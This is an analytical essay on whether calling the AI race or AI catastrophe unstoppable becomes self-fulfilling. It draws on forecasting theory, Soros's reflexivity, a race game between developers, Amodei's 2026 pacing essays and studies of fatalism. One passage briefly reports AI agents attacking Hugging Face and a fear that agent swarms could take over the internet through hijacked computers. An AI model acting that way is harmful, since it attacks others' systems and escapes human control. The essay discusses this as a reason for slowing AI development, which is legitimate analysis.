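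Boeken and his colleagues prove that the method works reliably only if the condition accounts for all of the forecast's influence on the outcome. "If governments sign a treaty" may be too vague. A forecast that a treaty would cut the risk to 20% might encourage governments to sign but also make them lax about inspections, leaving the risk under the treaty above 20%. The forecaster could specify the number of inspectors and the penalties, but each added detail multiplies the cases to assess.

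Nobody can check a forecast about an option that was rejected, so ordinary scoring rules can give forecasters a reason to misstate it. Suppose an expert believes the risk is 99% if the AI race continues and 30% after a halt. If the expert reports both figures, governments impose the halt, and the expected Brier penalty for the 30% forecast is 0.21. If the expert instead says the risk is 99% either way, governments see no reason to stop. The race continues, the 99% forecast is accurate, and its expected penalty is about 0.01. The expert therefore gets a better expected score by falsely declaring catastrophe unstoppable.

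Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies. When the forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, the forecaster's pay can depend partly on how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which removes the reason to recommend a predictable disaster. The other remedy is to estimate directly the gap between the forecast and the true probability. For a yes-or-no event, this requires more than one outcome under the same conditions, and nobody can repeat an AI catastrophe.

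A minister who hears "80% without a halt and 20% with one" will probably ask how likely a halt is. The answer is another public forecast about human conduct, so it has all the difficulties of the original.

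## Soros's reflexivity and the belief that the AI race cannot be stopped

Companies, investors and governments repeatedly form a view of whether anyone can stop the AI race, act on it, see what happens and revise their view. The hedge fund manager George Soros developed a theory of such loops, which he called reflexivity. He had studied under the philosopher Karl Popper in London, and he first published the theory in 1987. Economists largely ignored it until the financial crisis of 2008. In 2013 the *Journal of Economic Methodology* devoted an issue to it, which included a new essay by Soros, "Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle".

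### Fallibility and reflexivity

Soros starts from two principles. The first, fallibility, is that people never perfectly understand a situation they are part of. They can know individual facts, but their overall picture is biased, inconsistent or both. The second, reflexivity, is that people act on these faulty pictures and so change the situation.

Soros says thinking has two functions. The cognitive function is to understand the world, so facts influence what people think. The manipulative function is to change the world in the thinker's interest, so what people think also influences the facts. When both operate at once, facts and beliefs depend on each other. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes. "I love you" is reflexive, because the other person's response may change the speaker's feelings and so whether the statement is true. "Nobody can stop AI" is also reflexive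 when the speaker is an investor deciding whether to fund it.

Soros concludes that people in such situations often face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where they don't know the probabilities and may not even know what could happen. Grunberg and Modigliani, by contrast, assumed that a forecaster could calculate a correct forecast from a definite reaction function.

### Boom and bust

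Soros distinguishes two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback brings people's views and the facts closer together, and may end in an equilibrium. Positive feedback reinforces itself and drives them further apart, until the views become so unrealistic that people have to abandon them.

A boom begins when a real trend and a misconception about it reinforce each other. In a property boom, the trend is cheap credit. Banks lend more, buyers bid up the price of houses, and fewer borrowers default. The banks' own lending has pushed prices up, but they treat the high prices as independent evidence that their loans are safe, so they lend still more. If the boom survives a few setbacks, people become convinced that it will last. Later they begin to doubt it but carry on. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said shortly before the 2008 crisis, "We're still dancing." When prices turn,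 they fall faster than they rose, because people who borrowed to buy are forced to sell.

This differs from Merton's bank run, in which a false belief becomes true. In a boom, the facts move towards the belief, but the belief moves further ahead of them until it collapses. Soros describes such trends as "initially self-reinforcing but eventually self-defeating", and the self-reinforcing phase can last for years.

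His theory also differs from the fixed-point theorem, which shows that a correct forecast may exist but not that people will ever arrive at it. *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (Beinhocker, 2013) illustrates the possibilities with an equation, the logistic map. If a quantity is now *x*, its next value is *cx*(1 − *x*), where *c* is a constant. Starting from almost any value between 0 and 1, *x* settles at 0.5 if *c* is 2. If *c* is 3.2, *x* ends up alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80. If *c* is 3.9, *x* wanders chaotically, although it would stay at the fixed point, about 0.74, if it ever landed there exactly.

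Beinhocker adds that people in a reflexive system revise their own rules, while a thermostat always follows the same one. A government that has ignored ten years of warnings about AI might start heeding them after a single accident. That would change its reaction function, and a forecast that used to be a fixed point might no longer be one.

### What the critics said

Eighteen scholars responded to Soros in the special issue, according to INET Oxford, a research institute whose staff took part. One complaint was that the theory is vague. Beinhocker, who was sympathetic, tried to define it more precisely. Soros admitted that his approach was "still very rudimentary", and that much depended on whether anyone could model the feedback loops properly. Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, offered a mathematical model and simulations that supported the link he drew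 between reflexivity and markets far from equilibrium. It therefore seems possible to make the theory more precise, at least for financial markets.

Another complaint was that the theory is not new. Bronk (2013), in *Reflexivity unpacked*, broke it down into parts that other scholars had already analysed well, such as self-reinforcing feedback. Guala (2013), in *Reflexivity and equilibria*, argued that standard rational choice theory can describe Soros's loops using models with more than one equilibrium. Soros never claimed to have discovered reflexivity, and credited Knight, Keynes, Merton and Popper with recognising at least parts of it. He granted that he was stating the obvious "but only up to a point", since economists had gone to such lengths to ignore it. This is a fair defence against Bronk, but it doesn't answer Guala, who thought economists already had the tools they needed. But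 Davis (2013), in *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world*, credited Soros with an important analytical contribution, the pair of feedback loops that connects the two functions of thinking.

Several contributors also rejected Soros's claim that reflexivity separates the social sciences from the natural ones. In a postscript, he accepted Beinhocker's view that the sciences lie on a spectrum.

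Two of these criticisms are useful for thinking about AI. Bronk said Soros had neglected the narratives that people in a market share, and "the AI race" is one such narrative. Guala said the real difficulty is that people sometimes lack the information to identify equilibria and tipping points, a problem AI developers also face.

### How belief in an unstoppable race could confirm itself

Applied to AI, Soros's loop would run as follows:

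1. Executives and investors believe that somebody will build advanced AI whatever they do.
2. They therefore build it or fund it, because holding back would only cost them their share.
3. Their money and work produce rapid progress.
4. The progress convinces more people that nobody can stop AI, and they join in.

The trend is real. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. The misconception would be that progress happens independently of the people who pay for it. An investor who cites recent progress as proof that AI is unstoppable resembles a bank that cites house prices its own lending has inflated.

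The investor has a better excuse than this comparison suggests. If one fund withdrew, AI would hardly slow, so each investor is right to think that the technology will advance without them. They are wrong only if they conclude that it would advance just as fast if they all withdrew.

If the loop follows Soros's pattern, expectations will eventually exceed what AI can deliver. Investors might find that profits fall short and stop paying for larger models, and development would then slow without anyone deciding to restrain it. But a boom can also end with the technology meeting expectations, and we can't use Soros's theory to predict which will happen.

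Racing can also lead to restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. In this loop, a faster race causes more alarming incidents, which lead people to slow it down. If the incidents then stop, companies may speed up again, so the race might alternate between sprints and pauses. Soros describes a similar exchange between markets and regulators, in which each crisis leads to reforms. But regulators can learn from a financial crisis because they survive it and keep their powers, and neither is guaranteed after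 a loss of control over AI.

### A game between two developers

Both loops are plausible, but that doesn't show that belief drives the race. A simple game makes the question more precise. Two developers each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| The developer's choice | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
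|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both sides do best if they slow down together, and either does worst if it slows down alone. Let *q* be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing has an expected payoff of 4*q*, and racing has an expected payoff of 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Slowing is better if 4*q* > 2 + *q*, which means *q* > 2/3.

The outcome therefore depends on what the two developers believe about each other. Both will race if each thinks the other will probably race, and both will slow if each is confident the other will slow, so either belief turns out to be correct. The belief that the race is unstoppable passes Biggs's counterfactual test here, because a different belief would have led to a different result. The two outcomes are the multiple equilibria Guala had in mind, with a tipping point at 2/3.

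When the game is repeated, Soros's feedback can turn a small difference in initial trust into opposite outcomes. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will slow, and after each round revises that estimate halfway towards what the other did. Both race, so their estimates fall to 30%. If they had started at 70%, both would have slowed and their estimates would have risen to 85%.

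The result changes if a developer who races while the other slows gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would capture an enormous market. Racing then has an expected payoff of 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 3*q*, which is more than the 4*q* from slowing for every possible *q*. Each developer races even if certain that the other will slow, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. They may well believe that the race is unstoppable, and they will be right, but their incentives cause the race, not that belief, so changing their minds about each other wouldn't end it.

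In the second version of the game, a penalty that reduced a developer's payoff from racing by 1.5 would make slowing the better choice whenever *q* was above 1/2. A penalty of more than 2 would make slowing better whatever the rival did. A penalty too weak to stop the race on its own may therefore still make trust between rivals matter where it hadn't before.

Slowing is harder when there are more developers. Suppose a company has four rivals, and slowing benefits it only if all four slow too. With the original payoffs, and if the rivals decide independently, the company would need to believe that each one is about 90% likely to slow before slowing itself. The belief that someone will always defect is therefore easier to sustain when there are many developers.

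### Which game the companies are playing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow down if necessary, but not for an immediate slowdown. It says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

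Leo Gao of OpenAI added a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". This fits both versions of the game, since a developer that slows alone gets nothing in either. The versions differ in what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals would slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can be decisive in the first version, where two developers that would both like to slow may race only because each doubts the other. In the second version, it would achieve nothing without enforcement.

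Russell reported that Amodei and Hassabis had both said they would stop if everyone else did, which fits the first version. But a company in the second version would have a reason to say the same, because it would benefit from encouraging its rivals to slow and then racing anyway. Even in the first version, a company that has already decided to race has this incentive, since it gets 3 if the other slows and only 2 if it doesn't. Statements of support for a slowdown are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do.

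### Talk of a race

If the first version is roughly right, talk alone could start a race by making rivals trust each other less. In "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of a race could make cooperation harder and help bring a race about. They distinguished this from the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. Merton's two governments made a similar mistake when they armed because each thought war inevitable. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was then racing the United States to build superintelligence, and that American insistence on such a race might provoke one.

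His argument depends on what the Chinese government would have done if Americans had talked differently, which nobody can observe. A government that sees how valuable advanced AI is may pursue it no matter what its rival says. In that case, race rhetoric would describe the incentives to race more than it created them.

Some critics accuse the people who warned about AI of accelerating it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces the founding of the leading laboratories to the movement that warned about AI. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, was a donor to the institute that became MIRI and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held to spread concern about AI, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders cited ideas about alignment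 when they left OpenAI in 2021. Landau-Taylor also says that in 2013 he asked the head of MIRI and another leader whether their campaign might speed up the research they opposed, and that both thought it entirely plausible.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time sceptic of language models, makes a similar charge in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026). He argues that people who announced that human-level AI was imminent gave AI companies free publicity and made governments want the technology. He suggests this may be partly why Pete Hegseth, who runs the US military, pressed so hard for access to it after Amodei resisted its use for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

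Landau-Taylor has good evidence about who founded and funded the laboratories, but weaker evidence about what would have happened otherwise. Google and others had commercial reasons to develop AI, and falling computing costs would have made large models possible even if nobody had worried about extinction. The warnings probably brought some of the work forward, though it is hard to say by how much. Marcus's argument also relies on the claim that the warnings oversold the technology. As AI has become more capable, there is less reason to think that governments needed alarmists to make them want it.

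The founders whom Landau-Taylor describes heard from these warnings that superintelligence was possible and extremely powerful, and that its dangers depended on who built it. If they had heard instead that catastrophe was certain, and believed that nobody could make superintelligence safe, they would have had no safety reason to start a laboratory. The acceleration he describes is therefore a reason to worry about how people will use a warning, but it is not an example of self-fulfilling despair.

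### "Inevitable" as a sales pitch

Companies that sell AI benefit if customers think they will eventually have to use it. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Véliz (2026) argues that a technology executive who predicts the triumph of his own product is seeking power rather than knowledge. People who believe him will buy the product and make the prediction come true. To believe such predictions uncritically, she writes, "amounts to obeying in advance". She points to smart glasses, which customers rejected when the industry tried to sell them before.

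In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, climate journalist Amy Westervelt (2026) compares AI with climate policy. She says that for a decade people have heard, often from those with a vested interest in making it true, that the world will inevitably exceed 1.5 degrees of warming and have to rely on capturing carbon afterwards. She is less angry with people who deny a crisis than with self-described moderates who accept that it is real and preventable but call it inevitable anyway.

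A speaker's interests are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't show that it is false. In the second version of the game, a salesman who said the race would continue unless someone changed the incentives would be right. Véliz also applies her suspicion to the recent warning of a more than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity. Some executives may benefit from sounding alarming, since danger implies power. But a company that wants customers to think its product is inevitable has much less reason to say that catastrophe is unstoppable than to say that the race is, because it has little to gain from persuading customers that the product will inevitably kill them.

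### Amodei's change of position

Amodei has made some of the best-known claims about the AI race. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that AI progress was "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop", but that people could still change how it happened, such as the order in which companies built things. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he wrote. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him in January as saying that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". He did not think disaster was inevitable, but according to Semafor he considered it plausible and wanted democracies to move quickly enough to stay ahead of autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

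By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to coordinate worldwide. He explained that he had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and studying them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

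Amodei's change of position is smaller than it looks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He had changed his mind about the speed of development, but not about whether anyone could stop it. His 2025 bus metaphor, however, had offered steering as the only alternative to stopping and left out braking. He also rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices could change the odds. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which seems to conflict with his claim that stopping is infeasible. Presumably he meant that one company could stop, but the world could not.

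His rivals responded quickly. On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If everyone had been racing only because they thought everyone else would, a public signal like this could have changed their minds. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, was more cautious and pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration.

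### Whether behaviour changed as well

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones, and it had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

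These actions are better evidence than the endorsements, because a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would have preferred not to take them. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but it is little more than a tenth of a year, and he had said that a year or two might be needed. One company's delay also slows the whole field by less, since others can keep going. In the game, a developer that slows alone gets the worst payoff, so Anthropic's willingness to do it suggests that a short delay does a leading company fairly little harm.

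Anthropic's lead also complicates the evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would benefit the leader most. Suppose that slowing together is worth 4 to the leader but only 2.5 to the company in second place, which would lose its chance to catch up. With the other payoffs as in the first version, the second company would always do better by racing. A leader that realised this would race too. An agreement might therefore have to offer the companies that are behind something in return for slowing down, or compel them to do so.

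Anthropic's strategy may also have helped create the race that the company wants to slow. Amodei argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic therefore induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

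The next evidence will come from Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay by echoing his call for guardrails, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down too. If rivals respond with comparable delays that outsiders can verify, the belief that nobody would slow down probably helped keep them racing. If they use the six weeks to catch up, that would suggest that the incentives to race are strong enough to keep them racing without that belief, though they might also do so because they doubt that Anthropic will keep to its delay.

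## Does being told it is too late make people stop trying?

An executive who believes that nobody can stop the AI race has a reason to keep racing. People who want to prevent a catastrophe might respond to the same kind of belief by giving up. Climate campaigners have worried about this for years. *I have no future*, a commentary on climate "doomism", argues that the belief that it is too late "produces a state of despair that undermines action". Applied to AI, the argument that declarations of unstoppability demobilize people has four premises:

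1. People who hear the declaration come to believe it.
2. Believing it lowers their efficacy beliefs, meaning their confidence that they or their group can change the outcome.
3. People with lower efficacy beliefs make less effort.
4. The effort they no longer make would have helped to prevent the catastrophe.

The effect can shrink at every step. Suppose that a declaration convinces 10% of the people who hear it, that half of those lose confidence in their own efforts, and that the discouraged people then do 40% less. If everyone had been contributing equally, total effort falls by only 2%. (These figures are invented.)

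The closest evidence comes from research on the Covid-19 pandemic, climate change, elections, and AI in schools and the job market. None of it concerns people who had just heard that an AI catastrophe was unstoppable.

### Do people believe it?

People tend to discount confident forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an imaginary Senate race. Participants told that the candidate they agreed with had an 87% chance of winning put the chance at about 70% on average. That was reasonable, since forecasters often underestimate how wrong polls can be.

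Forecasts about AI have met similar resistance. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults about automation. Some were told that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), these dates hardly changed people's views on when jobs would disappear or what the government should do about it. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased their worry about losing jobs, perhaps because they found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. If so, most people may not believe a declaration that catastrophe is certain and close.

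*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) comes closest to testing an "it is unstoppable" message. On 27 March 2020, in the second week of the American campaign to slow the virus, Hayes and Clerk randomly assigned people to three groups, and they analysed answers from 851 of them. One group read an opinion piece whose author called the virus unstoppable, doubted that people would keep their distance for two years, and preferred to let it run its course. Another read that distancing worked and would allow time to develop a vaccine. The third read nothing.

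Everyone then rated 16 statements, such as "There is no effective way to stop covid-19 from spreading", on a seven-point scale. Compared with reading nothing, reading the fatalistic essay increased fatalism by only 0.17 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point. The average score across all three groups was 2.6, well below the midpoint of 4, so most participants still thought people could do something about the virus.

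They had read a single essay by a stranger. An AI safety researcher who hears the same message for years from colleagues they admire might find it much harder to dismiss.

### Does believing it make people feel powerless?

*Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* uses the psychologist Albert Bandura's distinction between personal efficacy, the belief that you can perform an action, and outcome expectancy, the belief that the action will have the result you want. A declaration that AI catastrophe is unstoppable threatens only outcome expectancy. An engineer who accepts it may still be sure she can build a good system for monitoring AI models, but she will no longer expect the system to prevent a catastrophe.

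It follows almost logically that someone fully convinced that AI catastrophe is unstoppable would stop trying to prevent it. But most people who hear this claim are only partly convinced, and how much confidence they lose that trying will help is an empirical question.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, gave some students at Nanjing University a passage describing climate change as intractable and others a neutral description of environmental problems. The 98 students who read about intractability were more likely to think that their own actions made no difference, scoring 14.5 on a scale from 4 to 16, compared with 10.7 for the other 83. They also rated themselves less likely to do things like eat less meat, at about 4.5 out of 7 compared with 5.4. That difference is 0.73 standard deviations, far larger than any effect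 Hayes and Clerk found.

There are several reasons not to rely on that figure. The students stated their intentions immediately after reading the passage, when they could easily guess what the researchers expected. Xiang and colleagues used "intractability" to mean that individuals acting alone can't solve the problem, which is compatible with governments solving it. They asked whether climate change was unstoppable only before the students read the passage, so the experiment can't show whether reading it changed that belief. The published figures also contain at least one error, a standard deviation of 5.58 for the scores that averaged 14.5. On a scale from 4 to 16, scores with that average can't have a standard deviation much above 4.

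### Do people who feel powerless do less?

In two international surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less willing to pay to address it and less likely to change their behaviour. In the Covid-19 experiment, fatalism had a very strong negative correlation (−0.78) with support for measures such as distancing.

But part of that correlation comes from overlap between the questions. One of the statements used to measure fatalism was "Social distancing is NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and most of the questions about support asked whether people intended to keep their distance.

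Inaction can also cause fatalism. Someone who doesn't want to stop flying may find it comforting to think that flying less would achieve nothing. Hayes and Clerk mention research by Lifshin and colleagues suggesting that people may want to feel helpless against a virus, because helplessness excuses them from acting and makes them less anxious. Hayes and Clerk's own results partly fit this account. After adjusting for other negative emotions, more fatalistic participants were slightly more depressed but slightly less afraid. If people use a declaration that it is too late as an excuse, the declaration did no damage, because they would have done little anyway.

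Random assignment avoids this problem, and when Hayes and Clerk compared the groups, the strong relationship disappeared. People who read that the virus was unstoppable supported mitigation as much as people who read nothing. Given the number of participants, the experiment could have missed a fall in support of up to about 0.17 standard deviations, but probably not a much larger one. The optimistic essay did raise support, by 0.21 standard deviations.

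Hayes and Clerk suspect that the essay made some readers fatalistic and less supportive, while others rebelled against the message and became more supportive (psychologists call this reactance), and that the two effects cancelled out. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. They estimate that the essay reduced support by 0.13 points through increased fatalism, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.266 to 0.003, which just includes zero. They also looked for personality traits that predicted which way a reader would react and found none.

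If some readers did rebel, they may have been reacting more to the author's advice to let the virus spread, which many people would have found callous, than to his prediction. People who declare an AI catastrophe unstoppable usually dread it, and readers who sympathise with them have less to rebel against.

A different study of the pandemic did find signs of people giving up. In *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022) report a "fatalism effect": the more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to protect themselves against it. One explanation is that a precaution seems pointless to someone who expects to catch the virus eventually. The finding is tentative real-world evidence that alarm motivates people only up to a point, after which they give up. Participants had greatly overestimated how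 infectious the virus was, and expert estimates only partly corrected them.

### Gloomy messages about the climate

Most climate experiments have tested only the effect of frightening people, not the effect of telling them it is too late. Critics of "doom and gloom" often treat the two as the same thing.

The largest of these studies, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a message designed to arouse negative emotions. Willingness to share climate information on social media was 12.1% higher among people who received this message than among a control group who read a passage of literature. None of the other ten increased willingness to share as much.

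Participants could then do a tedious task to have real trees planted. They searched pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. People who had received the gloomy message appeared to do less of this work than the control group. Members of the team wrote in Scientific American that gloom had backfired when the action required effort, and that "individual-level actions might seem futile" when the stakes are so enormous.

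The demobilization argument predicts this drop in tree planting, but the time the messages took may also explain it. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to get through, and people who had already spent more time on the survey may have just wanted to finish. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other messages now appeared to increase tree planting.

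Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, gave 3,055 people from the same project a task that separated effort from time. In each round, participants could rest for ten seconds and earn a small donation for charity, or click a set number of boxes in the same ten seconds and earn a larger one. The number ranged from 50% to 95% of the most each person could manage. A message that made climate change feel less distant had appeared to reduce tree planting, but it increased effort on this task. The tree-planting results are therefore poor evidence that a message discourages people. Two messages consistently increased effort, and the gloomy message was not one of them.

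If a sense of futility were the main obstacle, telling people that their actions work should motivate them especially well. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, and some of these approaches told people that their actions work. The approaches that were best at getting people to share news articles instead emphasised the social relevance of climate change. But sharing an article takes so little effort that people may do it without much hope of changing anything.

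### Voting when the result looks certain

Elections provide better evidence about hopelessness, because a voter can be almost sure that one more vote won't change the result. Political scientists often describe the decision with a formula that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968. A person should vote if

*P* × *B* + *D* > *C*,

where *P* is the perceived probability of casting the deciding vote, *B* is the benefit if the preferred side wins, *D* is the value the person places on doing their duty, and *C* is the cost of voting. A confident forecast pushes *P* towards zero. People then vote only if *D* is greater than *C*.

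Westwood and colleagues tested whether one-sided forecasts discourage voting, using a game for money with 1,171 people. Participants started with $15 and joined one of two teams at random in each of five rounds. They gained $2 if their team won the round and lost $2 if it lost, and they could pay $1 to vote for it. A deciding vote was worth $4, so anyone who cared only about money should have voted only if they had at least a 25% chance of casting one, which would be rare. Many people voted anyway, but fewer did so when the forecast was one-sided. Voting was 3.4% lower in teams whose chance of winning was 20 points away from even than in teams in an even contest, and 6.9% lower at 40 points. The drop was about the same whether the team was ahead or behind, with no detectable difference between the two.

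One natural experiment comes closer to the situation of people being told it is too late. Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had revealed the likely winner. Research that Westwood and colleagues cite found that this reduced turnout by 12 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether forecasts have the same effect in ordinary elections. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen combined four studies with 854 participants and found that presenting a forecast as a probability had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Westwood's team replied that saying you will vote costs nothing. In their own survey, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw, and a clear effect appeared only in the game, where voting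 cost money. Gelman considered Urminsky and Shen's estimate too imprecise to settle the question, and did not know whether forecasts could swing an election.

The reply by Westwood's team also applies to the experiments on Covid-19 and Chinese students, which measured only what people said they would do. If discouragement shows up mainly when people have to give something up to act, those experiments may have understated it.

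Duty works in the other direction. People owe very little to a team that exists for one round of a game, so *D* is small and they have little reason to vote except to win. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may carry on after losing all hope, because they would be ashamed to stop or are angry with the companies. If they do, the third premise is false for them, and a declaration won't reduce their effort even if it persuades them completely.

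Solidarity may have a similar effect, but it is hard to separate from hope. In another of their studies, Xiang and colleagues found that 94 students with a strongly collectivist outlook were more willing to act on climate change than 62 with a strongly individualist one. But the collectivists also thought the problem was less intractable. Belonging to a group may have made them feel their actions counted. If so, their willingness to act is not evidence that people persist without hope.

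Volunteers who despair may quit before salaried safety researchers do, unless their sense of duty is unusually strong. A researcher can keep doing the job for the salary, while a volunteer who gives up evenings and weekends has more to gain by stopping.

### AI in schools and at work

Studies of how people react to claims about AI concern less frightening subjects than extinction. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (2026), Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff introduce the term "AI resignation" for young people's sense that AI is inevitable and that they have little power over the future, based on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18 in 2024 and 2025. The pupils relied on ChatGPT for schoolwork but worried about losing the ability to think for themselves. "I think we're all just getting dumber," one said. Many had tried to limit their screen time with app locks but switched them off again,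 and they tended to blame their own lack of self-control.

Siebold and colleagues attribute this resignation partly to public talk of AI as inevitable and partly to the technology itself. The workshops can't separate the two, but the pupils' accounts suggest that their experience with the technology mattered a great deal. A teenager who has failed five times to stay off TikTok can feel resigned without being told that resistance is useless. The workshops also concerned school, privacy and social media, so they are weak evidence of how the same pupils would respond to a claim that AI was going to kill everyone.

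*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI, automation and jobs. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician who was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the effects on the economy. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether participants would sign a petition.

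The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 64%. It did not significantly change people's willingness to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by about 3 points.

However, the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, and so presented the problem as serious but manageable, which is the opposite of declaring it unstoppable. The petition results also reveal little about effort. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did, and the researchers couldn't tell which statement the signers had read. When Battiston and colleagues contacted 2,991 participants again a couple of months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on their policy preferences.

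### When people give up on one approach

Despair about one way of preventing catastrophe can lead people to try another. MIRI appears to be an example. Two years after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" post, it turned from technical alignment research to campaigning for a halt.

It is hard to say how much despair about alignment contributed to the change, because MIRI had also become more hopeful about governments, and public interest in AI had grown greatly since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Even an institute that still had faith in its research would have found campaigning more promising in 2024.

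MIRI is therefore good evidence only that people who lose faith in one approach may switch to another they think could work. It is not a counterexample to the demobilization argument, because calling a catastrophe unstoppable means claiming that every approach will fail. If MIRI had also been certain that governments would never act, it would have had no reason to expect campaigning to prevent a catastrophe.

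The example shows how easily critics could mistake redirected effort for giving up. Anyone who counted only MIRI's technical papers would have concluded that it was doing less and might have blamed pessimism. Still, if alignment is easier to solve than MIRI thinks, the field lost some useful research when MIRI changed course.

### Whose effort would have mattered?

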